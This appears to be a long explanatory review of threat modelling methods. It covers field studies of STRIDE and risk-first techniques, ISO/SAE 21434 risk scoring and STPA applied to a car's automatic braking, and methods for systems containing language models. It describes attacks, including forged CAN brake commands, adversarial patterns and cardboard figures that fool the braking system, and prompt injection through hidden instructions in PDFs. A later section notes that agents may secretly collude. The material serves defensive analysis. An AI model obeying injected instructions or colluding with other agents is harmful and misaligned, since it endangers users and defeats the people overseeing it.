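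Several of the proposals were not new. Seven participants recommended the second login step, and people with an average of almost fifteen years in the field did not need a military framework to think of it. Stevens and colleagues reasonably answer that the agency had not taken these measures even though it complied with the applicable federal, state and local standards. Something about the study led the agency to adopt them, but it may not have been the method.

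The results may have come from the hour that each person spent explaining their own job to an attentive outsider. They may equally have come from what happened a week later, when six participants turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, with work planned in two-week periods and senior leaders following the progress. Some evidence suggests that the finer points of the method were not the cause, because people who could not reliably tell its parts apart still produced useful plans with it. In the 30-day survey, only 13 of the 25 participants could pick out a critical capability from three options, when guessing would have given about eight.

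The setting was favourable too. The agency chose to take part, its staff volunteered, its leaders graded the plans, and Colin Ahern, one of the paper's authors, worked there. Cyber Command also absorbed the city's previous cybersecurity division midway through the study, and a new agency may well have had the money and authority to install more monitoring anyway. The researchers worried that participants would tell them what they wanted to hear, so they made the surveys anonymous and stayed away for 30 days before the last one. These precautions make the survey answers more trustworthy, but they cannot show what a less willing agency would have done.

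A better test would give a second group the same two hours, the same interviewer and the same access to leaders, but just ask them what they would fix. Without that comparison, the study supports only the fairly modest claim that a short period of structured thinking, in an organisation ready to act on the results, can quickly lead to defences that stop real attacks. The authors accept that another method, or other training, might have done as well or better.

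### Programmes in other large organisations

Later field studies have mostly asked practitioners about their work and have not counted attacks. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 security specialists at seven organisations with thousands of employees each, in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. These organisations had adopted threat modelling by choice, and most of the interviewees were promoting it internally, so their accounts are, if anything, likely to be too favourable.

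The threat modelling that interviewees described lacked most of what happened in the New York meeting room. Development teams were usually left to follow up on the results themselves, and whether they did depended on what the person in charge of the product considered important. Managers seldom attended the sessions and did not consistently check what came of them. All the interviewees thought that teams should revisit threat models periodically, but most teams did the work only once. Interviewees were reluctant to solve this with rules, because they expected compulsory threat modelling to become a box-ticking exercise.

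The interviewees also could not show that threat modelling worked, and one called its value "an article of faith". In one case, an analysis made while buying a system later prevented a ransomware attack, but Verreydt and colleagues describe such cases as rare compared with gains in developers' awareness of security. One interviewee suggested that when testers later try to break into a system, their findings could be compared with the threat model to identify what was missing from it. That would give at least a rough idea of recall, the share of real threats the model had included, without waiting for an attack.

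More recent work does not fill the gap, so the New York logs, despite their faults, remain unusual. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 interviewees agreed that threat modelling is widely used in practice and eight disagreed. Those who used it often used a lightweight form. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compares three methods using practitioners' ratings, which are also opinions.

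### Starting from goals or from a diagram

Most organisations start from a different point than Cyber Command's staff did. In a survey by the practitioners' group Threat Modeling Connect, 88% of respondents said their company's approach included STRIDE, according to Shostack + Friends' *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*. Some of them probably use it loosely, as a prompt for discussion, as the Dutch teams did. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that free-form brainstorming is not STRIDE, because only the chart makes the technique systematic.

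Centre of gravity analysis covers less than the chart but is more focused. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) classes it as "risk-first", meaning that analysts decide what matters before they look for threats, and adds that few people have used it on software. The closest thing to a direct comparison is in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, where Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared a different risk-first technique, eSTRIDE, with ordinary STRIDE at two automotive firms. Each firm had one team per technique.

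An eSTRIDE team still draws a diagram, but marks on it which assets matter and in what respect. For a software update to a truck, the team might decide that the software must arrive unaltered but need not be secret. It then follows the software from the store to the truck, skips threats to secrecy, and ignores parts of the diagram that no important asset passes through. The teams reported these valid threats:

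| Priority of threat | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving firm, STRIDE | Self-driving firm, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |

The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the other teams. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team had an extra member and took 80 minutes longer, which could explain some of the difference, but at the self-driving firm it finished 75 minutes sooner than the other team. With only four teams, the mix of people may have mattered more than the technique. Tuma and colleagues had also developed eSTRIDE, and Tuma marked the answers, consulting the firms' experts on doubtful cases.

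At the truck maker, the STRIDE team reported six threats that the eSTRIDE team did not. All were of medium or low priority, and the eSTRIDE team had considered three of them and judged them infeasible. At the self-driving firm, the eSTRIDE team's focus led it to miss two high-priority threats that the STRIDE team found, while the STRIDE team missed eleven that the eSTRIDE team found.

In New York, starting from goals also revealed threats that a data flow diagram would not normally show, such as an untested disaster plan. Four participants realised that their work depended on personal relationships with people in other agencies, which a change of political leadership could suddenly end. They had never thought of this as a vulnerability. Two suggested putting such arrangements into law, or at least into written agreements with the police.

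The method's weakness is that it defines a critical vulnerability as something that stops the centre of gravity from working, and many serious attacks don't do that. Suppose the company with the office assistant makes quick answers for staff its goal and names the assistant service as its centre of gravity. The analysis will readily identify an outage at the model's supplier or a corrupted document store. It could easily miss a hostile email that extracts a confidential document, because the assistant keeps answering questions during the attack. An analyst can avoid this by including secrecy in the goal, as the groups working on the imaginary online shop did when they listed protecting customer data among its critical capabilities. But the analyst has to think of doing so, whereas the STRIDE chart lists information disclosure as a threat to every store and flow.

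The results also depend heavily on which centre is chosen. Sixteen of the 18 technicians chose a piece of digital security equipment, such as a firewall or a server, and so put much of their effort into protecting the city's defences and less into the services behind them. One of the two participants who did not find the method useful objected that cloud computing puts part of the centre in "this other castle somewhere out there". The office assistant's hosted model raises the same problem, though the diagram does show that dependence as an arrow across a trust boundary.

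## Ranking threats to a car's automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. An attack on it can kill people, and the attacker may not need to touch the car, because the system acts on whatever it detects in the road. Engineers use one method to score and rank such threats, and another to look for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed.

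Suppose a car has a simplified automatic braking system. A camera sends images to a vision model, a program trained on example images to recognise vehicles and people. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead. A controller brakes only if both the vision model and the radar detect an obstacle, so that a metal sign doesn't stop the car. The controller sends its command to the brakes over the CAN bus, an internal network that the car's control units share.

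### Scoring two threats

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. A team first defines the item, which is the component or set of components that provides one function of the vehicle. The team then lists the item's assets, which the standard defines as objects that have value or contribute to value, according to *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023). For each asset, the team describes the possible harm (a damage scenario) and how someone could cause it (a threat scenario).

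| | Forged messages | Altered scene |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The brake command on the CAN bus | The vision model's report of what is ahead |
| Property lost | Integrity | Integrity |
| Threat scenario | Someone sends a false brake command | Someone covers a parked trailer with a printed pattern that the model does not recognise as a vehicle |
| Damage scenario | The car brakes hard on a clear motorway and the car behind hits it | The car drives into the trailer |
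| Impact | Severe | Severe |

The team rates the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) states that the safety rating must come from ISO 26262, the industry's standard on dangerous malfunctions. Either crash could kill someone, so both threats are severe.

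Next, the team looks for attack paths, either working down from each threat with an attack tree or working up from known weaknesses. Suppose it finds three ways to forge a brake command. An attacker could gain access remotely through the car's mobile connection, a dishonest mechanic could leave a small device plugged into the diagnostic port, or an intruder could break into the car and do the same.

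The standard does not prescribe a way to rate how feasible each path is, but it gives three examples. One adds up points for five things an attacker needs, so a higher total means a less feasible attack. Breier and Hou (2026) reproduce the scale in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. The scores below are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

| What the attacker needs | Range of points | Forged, remote | Forged, mechanic | Forged, intruder | Altered scene |
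|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day) to 19 (over six months) | 17 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made tools) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 28 | 17 | 23 | 27 |
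| Feasibility | | Very low | Medium | Low | Very low |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. Forged messages therefore count as medium, because their most feasible path is the one involving the mechanic.

The team then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard's example matrix has these two rows for serious harm, which can be pieced together from Breier and Hou and from *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025):

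| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Forged messages get a 4 and the altered scene a 2. The last step is to choose whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain each risk.

The obvious way to reduce the risk from forged messages is to have the brakes reject any command that lacks a valid cryptographic code. The mechanic would then have to extract a key from one of the car's control units. If that takes months and specialised equipment, the total rises from 17 to 34 and the risk value falls to 2. Breier and Hou would not accept the higher total without evidence, such as a test, that the particular hardware resists extraction. If every car of the model shares one key, an attacker can also buy a spare unit and work on it at home for as long as necessary. Of ten published attacks on car components that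 Breier and Hou examined, seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. Since attackers often avoid the cryptography, locking down the diagnostic port may matter as much as adding the code.

The team might retain the risk of an altered scene because it assumes that nobody has published a pattern that works against this vision model. Under the standard, the team would record this reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which the manufacturer can then monitor.

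### How fragile the scores are

That claim needs monitoring because the rating depends heavily on what attackers already know. The first person to design a working pattern may need months and a good understanding of machine learning. Once the pattern is public, anyone with a printer can copy it in a day. The total for the altered scene then drops from 27 to 1 and its risk value rises from 2 to 5, though the car has not changed. Breier and Hou show the same effect for hardware attacks. One of their examples, a fault induced by an electromagnetic pulse, can receive any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker is and whether the method is already known.

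Small differences in judgement can matter as much. The scale gives 4 points for an attack that takes up to a month and 17 for one that takes up to six months. If the team thinks the mechanic's device would take five weeks to build instead of four, the total rises from 17 to 30 and the risk value falls from 4 to 2. That 13-point increase is larger than the medium and low bands combined. Breier and Hou report that Greiner and colleagues, who work in the industry, found that the approach gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality.

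The other two example approaches are simpler, but they have a worse problem. One looks only at where the attacker is, and rates any attack over a network as high and any attack that needs physical access as very low. The other uses part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and multiplies four numbers:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attacker's position, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user has to act. Physical access sets V to 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under either approach, the mechanic's device rates as very low whether the diagnostic port is open or locked. A team that looked only at the attacker's position would also rate the remote path as high, though it is the hardest of the three, and would probably spend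 its money there.

The altered scene fits none of these positions well, since the attacker touches neither the car nor any network. Even the five-part scale may be too simple for attacks on a learned model. Breier and Hou report that Schröder and Breier studied such attacks on automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort. The risk values are still useful for deciding what to discuss first, but a team should keep the five scores and the reasons for them, because no one can tell from a risk value of 2 alone what would raise it to 5.

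### Ranking before the search

A real car has far more than two threats, and scoring each one takes time. Tuma and colleagues, whose eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as their STRIDE teams, also recorded how the teams spent their time. The 15 participants trained for one day, then spent two more days in the same week drawing and analysing a real system from their own company. Most participants at the truck maker had security training or expertise, while nearly all those at the self-driving firm were novices. The diagrams averaged 42 elements at the truck maker and 56 at the self-driving firm.

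The STRIDE chart produced 44 questions for the office assistant's 13 elements. At that rate, it would produce about 190 for a diagram with 56 elements. In their most focused periods, the truck maker's teams took about five minutes to analyse one threat thoroughly. At that pace, 190 questions would take nearly 16 hours, but the self-driving firm's STRIDE team spent four and a quarter hours. A team with so little time has to skip questions or answer some superficially.

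The truck maker's STRIDE team seems to have done the latter. It reported 27 threats, and the researchers rejected 15 of them, mostly because they contained too little information to assess. Tuma and colleagues quote one entry that reads, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team described the same threat with a specific way of collecting the data, and the researchers accepted all 13 of its entries. The self-driving firm's teams showed no such gap, with 77% of the STRIDE team's entries and 70% of the eSTRIDE team's correct.

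The risk-first technique, eSTRIDE, did not make the teams faster. The truck maker's teams found 3.0 correct threats an hour with STRIDE and 2.6 with eSTRIDE, and the self-driving firm's teams found 5.7 and 5.6. The STRIDE teams reported more threats of medium and low priority. Ranking the threats at the end took them only 20 and 50 minutes. Most of the wasted effort is in finding, discussing and writing up threats that end up at the bottom of the ranking. The eSTRIDE teams avoided some of this work, but first spent 2 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 15 minutes marking assets and priorities on their diagrams.

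For the braking system, a risk-first team would decide that the brake command must be genuine and arrive on time, but need not be secret, because anyone can see a car brake. The team would then skip all the questions about disclosing the command. A wrong decision at the start can exclude a threat that matters. If the team gives the camera images a low priority because nobody would mind if they leaked, and doesn't consider whether they can mislead the car, it will leave out the altered scene before scoring it.

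Novices may be more likely to make this mistake. When the STRIDE teams ranked their own threats, the researchers agreed with 73% of the priorities at the truck maker but only 32% at the self-driving firm, where half the priorities were too high. For a very large system, a team could sensibly analyse the important assets first and then have someone experienced quickly review whatever it skipped.

### Looking for accidents in which nothing breaks

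System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering and treats an accident as a loss of control over a system, whether or not any part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. Analysts define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that lead to those actions. The security variant, STPA-Sec, follows the same steps but also considers deliberate interference in the fourth. The method applies to people and organisations as well as machines, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the risk of losing control of AI.

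The possible losses are death, injury and damage to vehicles. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, so a camera failure is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. The two main hazards are that the car comes too close to an obstacle and that it slows too sharply for the traffic behind to stop. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles.

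The control structure shows who controls what and what information they receive in return. The driver supervises the controller and can override it, the controller commands the brakes, and the brakes slow the car. The camera, radar and wheel-speed sensors send data to the controller, and a warning light informs the driver. The controller uses the sensor data to form what STPA calls a process model, its representation of the state of the car and the road.

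A brake command is unsafe only in certain circumstances, and there are four ways it can be unsafe:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | A person is in the car's path and the car does not brake |
| The controller gives the command | The road ahead is clear, another car is close behind, and the car brakes hard |
| The timing is wrong | The car brakes too late to avoid the person |
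| The duration is wrong | The car releases the brakes before it has stopped |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete. This means only that every unsafe command fits one of them, so analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which a command would be unsafe.

They also warn that the circumstances must describe the real state of the world, not what the controller believes. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) applies STPA to emergency braking, and one of its constraints requires the system to brake when an object is approaching and the system detects an imminent collision. In the altered-scene attack, the system detects nothing, so the car could drive into the trailer without violating this constraint. The paper leaves correct detection to further requirements, but a team that tested only this constraint would miss the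 attack.

In the last step, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe action. The altered scene is a case of a wrong process model, in which the controller's model represents the road as clear. Forged messages belong to a second kind of scenario, in which the controller works correctly but the brakes respond as if it had sent a command.

A process model can be wrong even when every part is working properly. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid system is operating, the wheel-speed signal can briefly fall to zero. The controller's process model then shows the aircraft as stopped, so the controller does not brake, though the aircraft is still moving along the runway.

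An attacker could cause something similar in the car. Suppose the designers have added a rule that suspends automatic braking for the rest of the trip if the camera and the radar keep disagreeing, since this usually means one of them is dirty or misaligned.

1. Someone sets up a row of cardboard figures along a road.
2. The vision model recognises each one as a person, as it learned to do from its example images.
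3. The radar gets almost no echo from the cardboard and reports no obstacle.
4. After several disagreements, the controller suspends automatic braking and turns on the warning light, as its rule requires.
5. A few streets later a child runs into the road. The driver does not react, and neither does the car.

No part has failed, but the rule is weak because its designers assumed that repeated disagreement meant a faulty sensor and did not consider that someone might cause the disagreement. One remedy would be to continue with gentler braking based on the camera alone.

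A team using the first method could also have found this threat by asking how someone might make automatic braking unavailable. STPA leads to it more directly, because analysts have to ask why the controller might not brake and how its model of the situation might be wrong. However, STPA does not estimate how likely scenarios are, and ranks them only by the losses they could lead to.

The two methods therefore work well together. On the standard's scale, an attack with the cardboard figures might need a week (1 point), a proficient attacker (3), restricted knowledge of the rule (3), an easy opportunity (1) and standard equipment (0). The total is only 8, which means high feasibility. Harm also requires a person in the road and an inattentive driver, so the team might argue about the impact. Even if it settles on "major", the risk value is 4, the same as for forged messages.

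### Keeping the assessment current after the sale

All these ratings can become outdated while the cars are on the road. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission a new vehicle model needs in countries that apply the regulation. The manufacturer needs an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle type and a certified system for managing cybersecurity, which the authorities must reassess at least every three years. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, audits the management system and interviews the people involved, according to its *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

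The risk assessment must cover the vehicle's parts, how they interact with each other and with outside systems, and every threat listed in an annex to the regulation. The annex includes malicious messages on the CAN bus. Its closest entry to an altered scene is probably interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", but the manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk. The authorities also test a sample of the protections, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated high. An unduly low rating can therefore make the authorities less likely to test a protection.

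The manufacturer's duties continue until no vehicle of the type is in use, which may be decades after production ends. It must have processes for keeping the risk assessment current, for detecting attacks and new vulnerabilities, and for judging whether existing protections still work against them. It must monitor continually, including cars that are already registered, and be able to use the vehicles' own data and logs to detect attacks, while respecting drivers' privacy and consent. At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its protections are still effective. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate.

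For the braking system, the monitoring could lead to changes like these:

| What the manufacturer learns | Entry to reopen | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a way in through the car's mobile connection | Forged messages, remote path | The total falls from 28 to about 4, and the threat's risk value rises from 4 to 5 |
| Logs show the brakes acting on commands that the controller never sent | Forged messages | An attack may be under way, so the team investigates before scoring anything |
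| Someone publishes a pattern that hides vehicles from this vision model | Altered scene | The risk value rises from 2 to 5, and the decision to retain the risk no longer holds |
| Many cars suspend automatic braking on the same stretch of road | Cardboard figures | The team changes the suspension rule |

The altered scene is the hardest of these to detect from a car's data. When the vision model misses the trailer, an ordinary log records only that the road was clear. To recognise an attack after a crash, the manufacturer would need the images from the last few seconds, or at least the conflicting radar data. The regulation requires data that investigators can use to analyse attempted or successful attacks, but storing pictures of the street makes the privacy condition harder to meet.

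UNECE requires a manufacturer to deal "within a reasonable timeframe" with threats that need a response, but does not specify how soon it must update the assessment after learning something new. It is stricter about changes to the vehicle. The manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification that affects the type's cybersecurity performance or the documents behind the approval, and the authority can then ask for further assessment and tests. In practice, the manufacturer must first judge whether a change has such an effect. A retrained vision model should probably count, because it may resist the patterns that fooled the old version but be vulnerable to others.

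The rules are also under revision. In May 2026 a UN working group was discussing simpler treatment of low-risk devices and a clearer way to assess intrinsic cyber risk, according to a status report listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

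## Methods for AI components, tried on a report-writing system

Researchers have proposed several threat modelling methods for software that contains AI, but few have tried them on a working product. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026), Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three of them to a local company's product. The product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, checks them, prepares each customer's records and writes market reports on request. Language models hosted on Microsoft Azure do part of this work. The product's data flow diagram has 10 processes, three of which use a language model, along with 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties.

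### What the STRIDE chart already asks

The chart used for the office assistant has six questions for each process, three for each store and each flow, and two for each outside party. For the report writer, that makes

10 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 27 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 166

questions, plus one for every store that holds logs.

The chart gives the team 166 questions, but it doesn't show what an attack on a language model looks like. One question is how an outsider might gain privileges in the process that reads PDF attachments. An analyst who has heard of prompt injection will think of a customer hiding an instruction in a PDF. An analyst who hasn't will probably think of a malformed file that crashes the PDF reader, note that the reader needs regular updates, and move on, having answered the question but missed the threat of prompt injection.

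### Three methods for the language-model parts

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025 and kept eight of 337 papers. Four of the eight deal with generative AI, and two of those describe the same tool, so the search found only three methods for a system of this kind.

Researchers at Ericsson, the telecoms company, wrote *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024) with future 6G networks in mind. To use the framework, an analyst sorts the parts of the system into data, model, environment and process, then works through a list of STRIDE threats and countermeasures for each group. The lists include attacks known from machine learning research, such as model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it many times, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

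ADMIn (Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input) starts from attacks. The analyst draws a diagram much like a data flow diagram, finds where an attacker could reach a dataset, model or input, and checks a fixed set of attacks for each. It also gives guidance on priorities and mitigations. The part about models was of little use here because the company calls a supplier's model and does not develop its own.

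ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three with its own software. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, set out seven steps:

1. The user states what the system is for, which asset matters most and which property of it to protect.
2. The user draws the architecture with a library of 72 symbols for AI assets.
3. The tool reads the assets off the drawing.
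4. It looks up threats to those assets in three public catalogues.
5. The user decides which threats apply.
6. The tool suggests countermeasures.
7. The user estimates how often each remaining risk might occur and what it would cost, and the tool simulates the total losses.

The tool's developers tested it on a platform for sharing clinical data. Four experts had already listed 44 threats to the platform by hand, and the tool's database of 96 threats included all 44. Seven people with no background in security then used the tool on the same architecture. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, found every relevant threat. This is impressive, but it is partly due to the database. A user who accepted all 96 entries would have a recall of 1.0 and, measured against the experts' list, a precision of 0.46 (44/96). Von der Assen and colleagues report no precision figure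 and concede that users still have to discard the less relevant threats themselves.

They also tried it at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm named customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the property to protect. The tool found ten assets in the drawing and showed the four that were relevant to confidentiality. The analysis continued with customer data alone, and filtering reduced its six threats to three, including sensitive data leaking through the prompt. The analysis set aside the case files because they came from another company and were not directly critical. But the model would read those files, and a hostile instruction in one could affect what it did with the customer data.

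The simulated losses also need careful interpretation. For lost customers, the firm estimated at most five incidents in ten years, costing up to 500,000 Swiss francs each, with 90% confidence in both ranges. The tool's pessimistic figure was 2.67 million francs, which is more than the 2.5 million that five incidents at 500,000 francs each would cost. Anyone presenting the total to a board should first find out how the tool combines the estimates.

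### What the three methods found

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the methods against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common risks from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. They limited the comparison to four processes that they counted as aided by AI, and to the flows into and out of them. They then matched each threat that a method produced to a category on the list.

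| OWASP category | Example in the report writer | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A PDF contains hidden instructions | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | A report reveals another customer's data | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Supply chain | The supplier's model or a code library is compromised | None | None | None |
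| Data and model poisoning | Someone plants false records | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling | Another program runs the model's text as code | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | The model can send or delete things it has no need to | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | The model reveals the company's standing instructions | None | None | None |
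| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Does not apply to this system | | | |
| Misinformation | A report contains an invented market figure | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | Huge attachments run up the bill | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

Of the nine categories that apply, the AI-as-a-Service framework produced threats in three and the other two methods in four each. All three did well on poisoned data, and two did well on prompt injection. No method produced any threats in the remaining five categories, some of which are ordinary risks for this product. The company depends on a supplier's model, which is a supply-chain risk, and it sells reports, so an invented figure damages what customers pay for. A model can invent a figure without any attack, which may be why methods built around attackers missed this risk. None of the three has symbols or threat lists for third-party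 libraries and other bought-in AI components.

A category counts as covered if a method produced any threat that the researchers could match to it. These counts do not measure recall as earlier sections use the word, because nobody had a list of the product's real threats to check against. A method that attaches "prompt injection" to every process with a language model gets full credit for that category. ThreatFinderAI may have had a small advantage, since one of its catalogues, the OWASP AI Exchange, comes from the same foundation as the categories used for scoring.

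The larger gap is that nobody analysed the product with plain STRIDE as a baseline. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues call STRIDE insufficient for risks specific to generative AI, but their results cannot show how many of the same threats a competent analyst would have found by working through the 166 questions. Plain STRIDE might well have done better on the empty rows, because it covers the whole diagram, whereas the comparison left out six processes, all the stores and both outside parties.

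### What the developers thought of them

Seven members of the product's development team rated each method on seven points, such as whether it found important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven. All three methods got their lowest ratings for threats that involve people as well as software, which fits the empty row for excessive agency.

The developers had not used any of the methods. They had read a report that described the three, listed the threats each had found and gave the OWASP comparison. Their effort ratings are therefore guesses. A tool that fills in a list automatically would look easy to them because they had not had to draw the diagram it needs.

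The developers consistently named prompt injection among the most valuable threats, along with data poisoning and information disclosure. Yet they rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for identifying important threats, even though the framework had missed prompt injection entirely and ADMIn had found it in all four processes. This mismatch is a reason to be wary of the other ratings too. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that the framework's more detailed threat descriptions helped. If so, the ratings partly reflect how well each list is written.

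The written comments are more useful. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and admitted that the team alone would not have caught data leaking through cloud services. For a team like this, almost any list that includes the main attacks on language models would be an improvement. Before adopting a method, the developers wanted templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a link to their existing task tracker.

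### How much AI needs a method of its own

*AAGATE* (2025), which describes a platform for governing AI agents, states that STRIDE is insufficient for them because it often misses risks that emerge from an agent's behaviour or cut across parts of the system. By contrast, *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds eight prompts for the parts that contain a language model. The prompts' initials form the name PHANTOM-B. The examples here apply these prompts to the report writer.

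| Prompt | What it might bring to mind |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A PDF tells the model to include another customer's figures |
| Hallucination | A report cites a market survey that does not exist |
| Anthropomorphization | The team tells the model to keep customers' data apart and trusts it to comply, as it would trust an employee |
| Non-explainability | A customer asks why the report advises leaving a market, and nobody can reconstruct the reason |
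| Training issues | Someone has planted web pages that make the model favour one supplier |
| Over-reliance | Reports go out without anyone reading them |
| Missing security engineering | The process that writes reports can open every customer's records |
| Biases | Reports rate firms from some countries lower for no good reason |

The list is attractive because a team can learn it in minutes and it fits on a wallet card. It is written for companies that call a model, so it skips threats that only a model's trainer could deal with. It also covers most of the rows that the three methods left empty. Hallucination leads to misinformation, over-reliance leads to excessive agency, and missing security engineering could lead to unsafe handling of outputs. The list's training issues cover part of the supply chain. Shostack regards the leak of a system prompt as ordinary information disclosure, which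 STRIDE has always included.

But Shostack deliberately leaves defences and most of the detail out of PHANTOM-B, so a developer who doesn't know how an injection attack works will learn little from the card alone. The item "Missing security engineering" is so broad that a team could tick it off without finding anything. Shostack developed the list with clients, but the white paper reports no trial, and the ratings in its table comparing PHANTOM-B with rival tools are his own. He reasonably suggests trying it to see if it fits.

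Other approaches take more work. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, arranged by the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to impact. It works best for examining a specific attack. For example, a team worried about a stolen model can follow the attacker's steps and check at each one whether its own system would allow it. Teams can also get much of the catalogue's value through other tools that draw on it, such as ThreatFinderAI. The drawback is that the team has to repeat the exercise for every attack it wants to consider. Shostack rates the effort of learning and using ATLAS as high, and notes that most of its tactics overlap with those in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional attacks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) adds that teams working through catalogues tend to rediscover what STRIDE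 already covers.

That complaint applies quite well to MAESTRO, which Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO divides a system of agents into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and each other

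The team assigns each component to a layer and works through that layer's list of threats. The lists for layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 each include denial of service, which a STRIDE chart would already cover for every process, data store and data flow.

MAESTRO is most useful where agents from different owners interact. The threats in layer 7 include agents that impersonate others, a falsified register of agents, and misleading descriptions of what an agent can do. Huang also warns of agents that secretly collude, a threat that an analyst using STRIDE or the OWASP list would not readily think of. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) similarly argues that the OWASP list cannot model behaviour that emerges among several agents. The report writer has no marketplace of agents, so much of layer 7 would not apply to it.

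Sorting threats into layers also takes judgement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, places a change to a tool's description in layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on exactly what the attacker changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers in three domains, so anyone who sorted threats into the original seven layers may have to sort them again.

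### Starting from what an attacker could gain

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), three researchers at Intel, object to attack catalogues for a different reason. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, they argue that new attacks appear too quickly to keep checking a product against each one. They propose analysing the product once, by asking what an attacker could gain over each of its AI assets, and reusing the answer.

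They distinguish eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the settings used in building a model, the criteria for testing or monitoring, and the results of testing or monitoring. An attacker may have one or more of nine capabilities for each asset. Four are degrees of reading, from seeing the whole asset to only noticing when someone uses it. Four are degrees of writing, and the ninth is making the asset unavailable.

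The most useful of the nine is "contribute", which means adding to an asset without being able to read the rest of it. This idea is rarely needed in conventional security, but it describes prompt injection exactly. A customer of the report writer has full control over a PDF. The model's input combines text from that PDF with the company's instructions and perhaps other records, none of which the customer can see. The customer can therefore use full control over the PDF to contribute to the whole input and influence the report.

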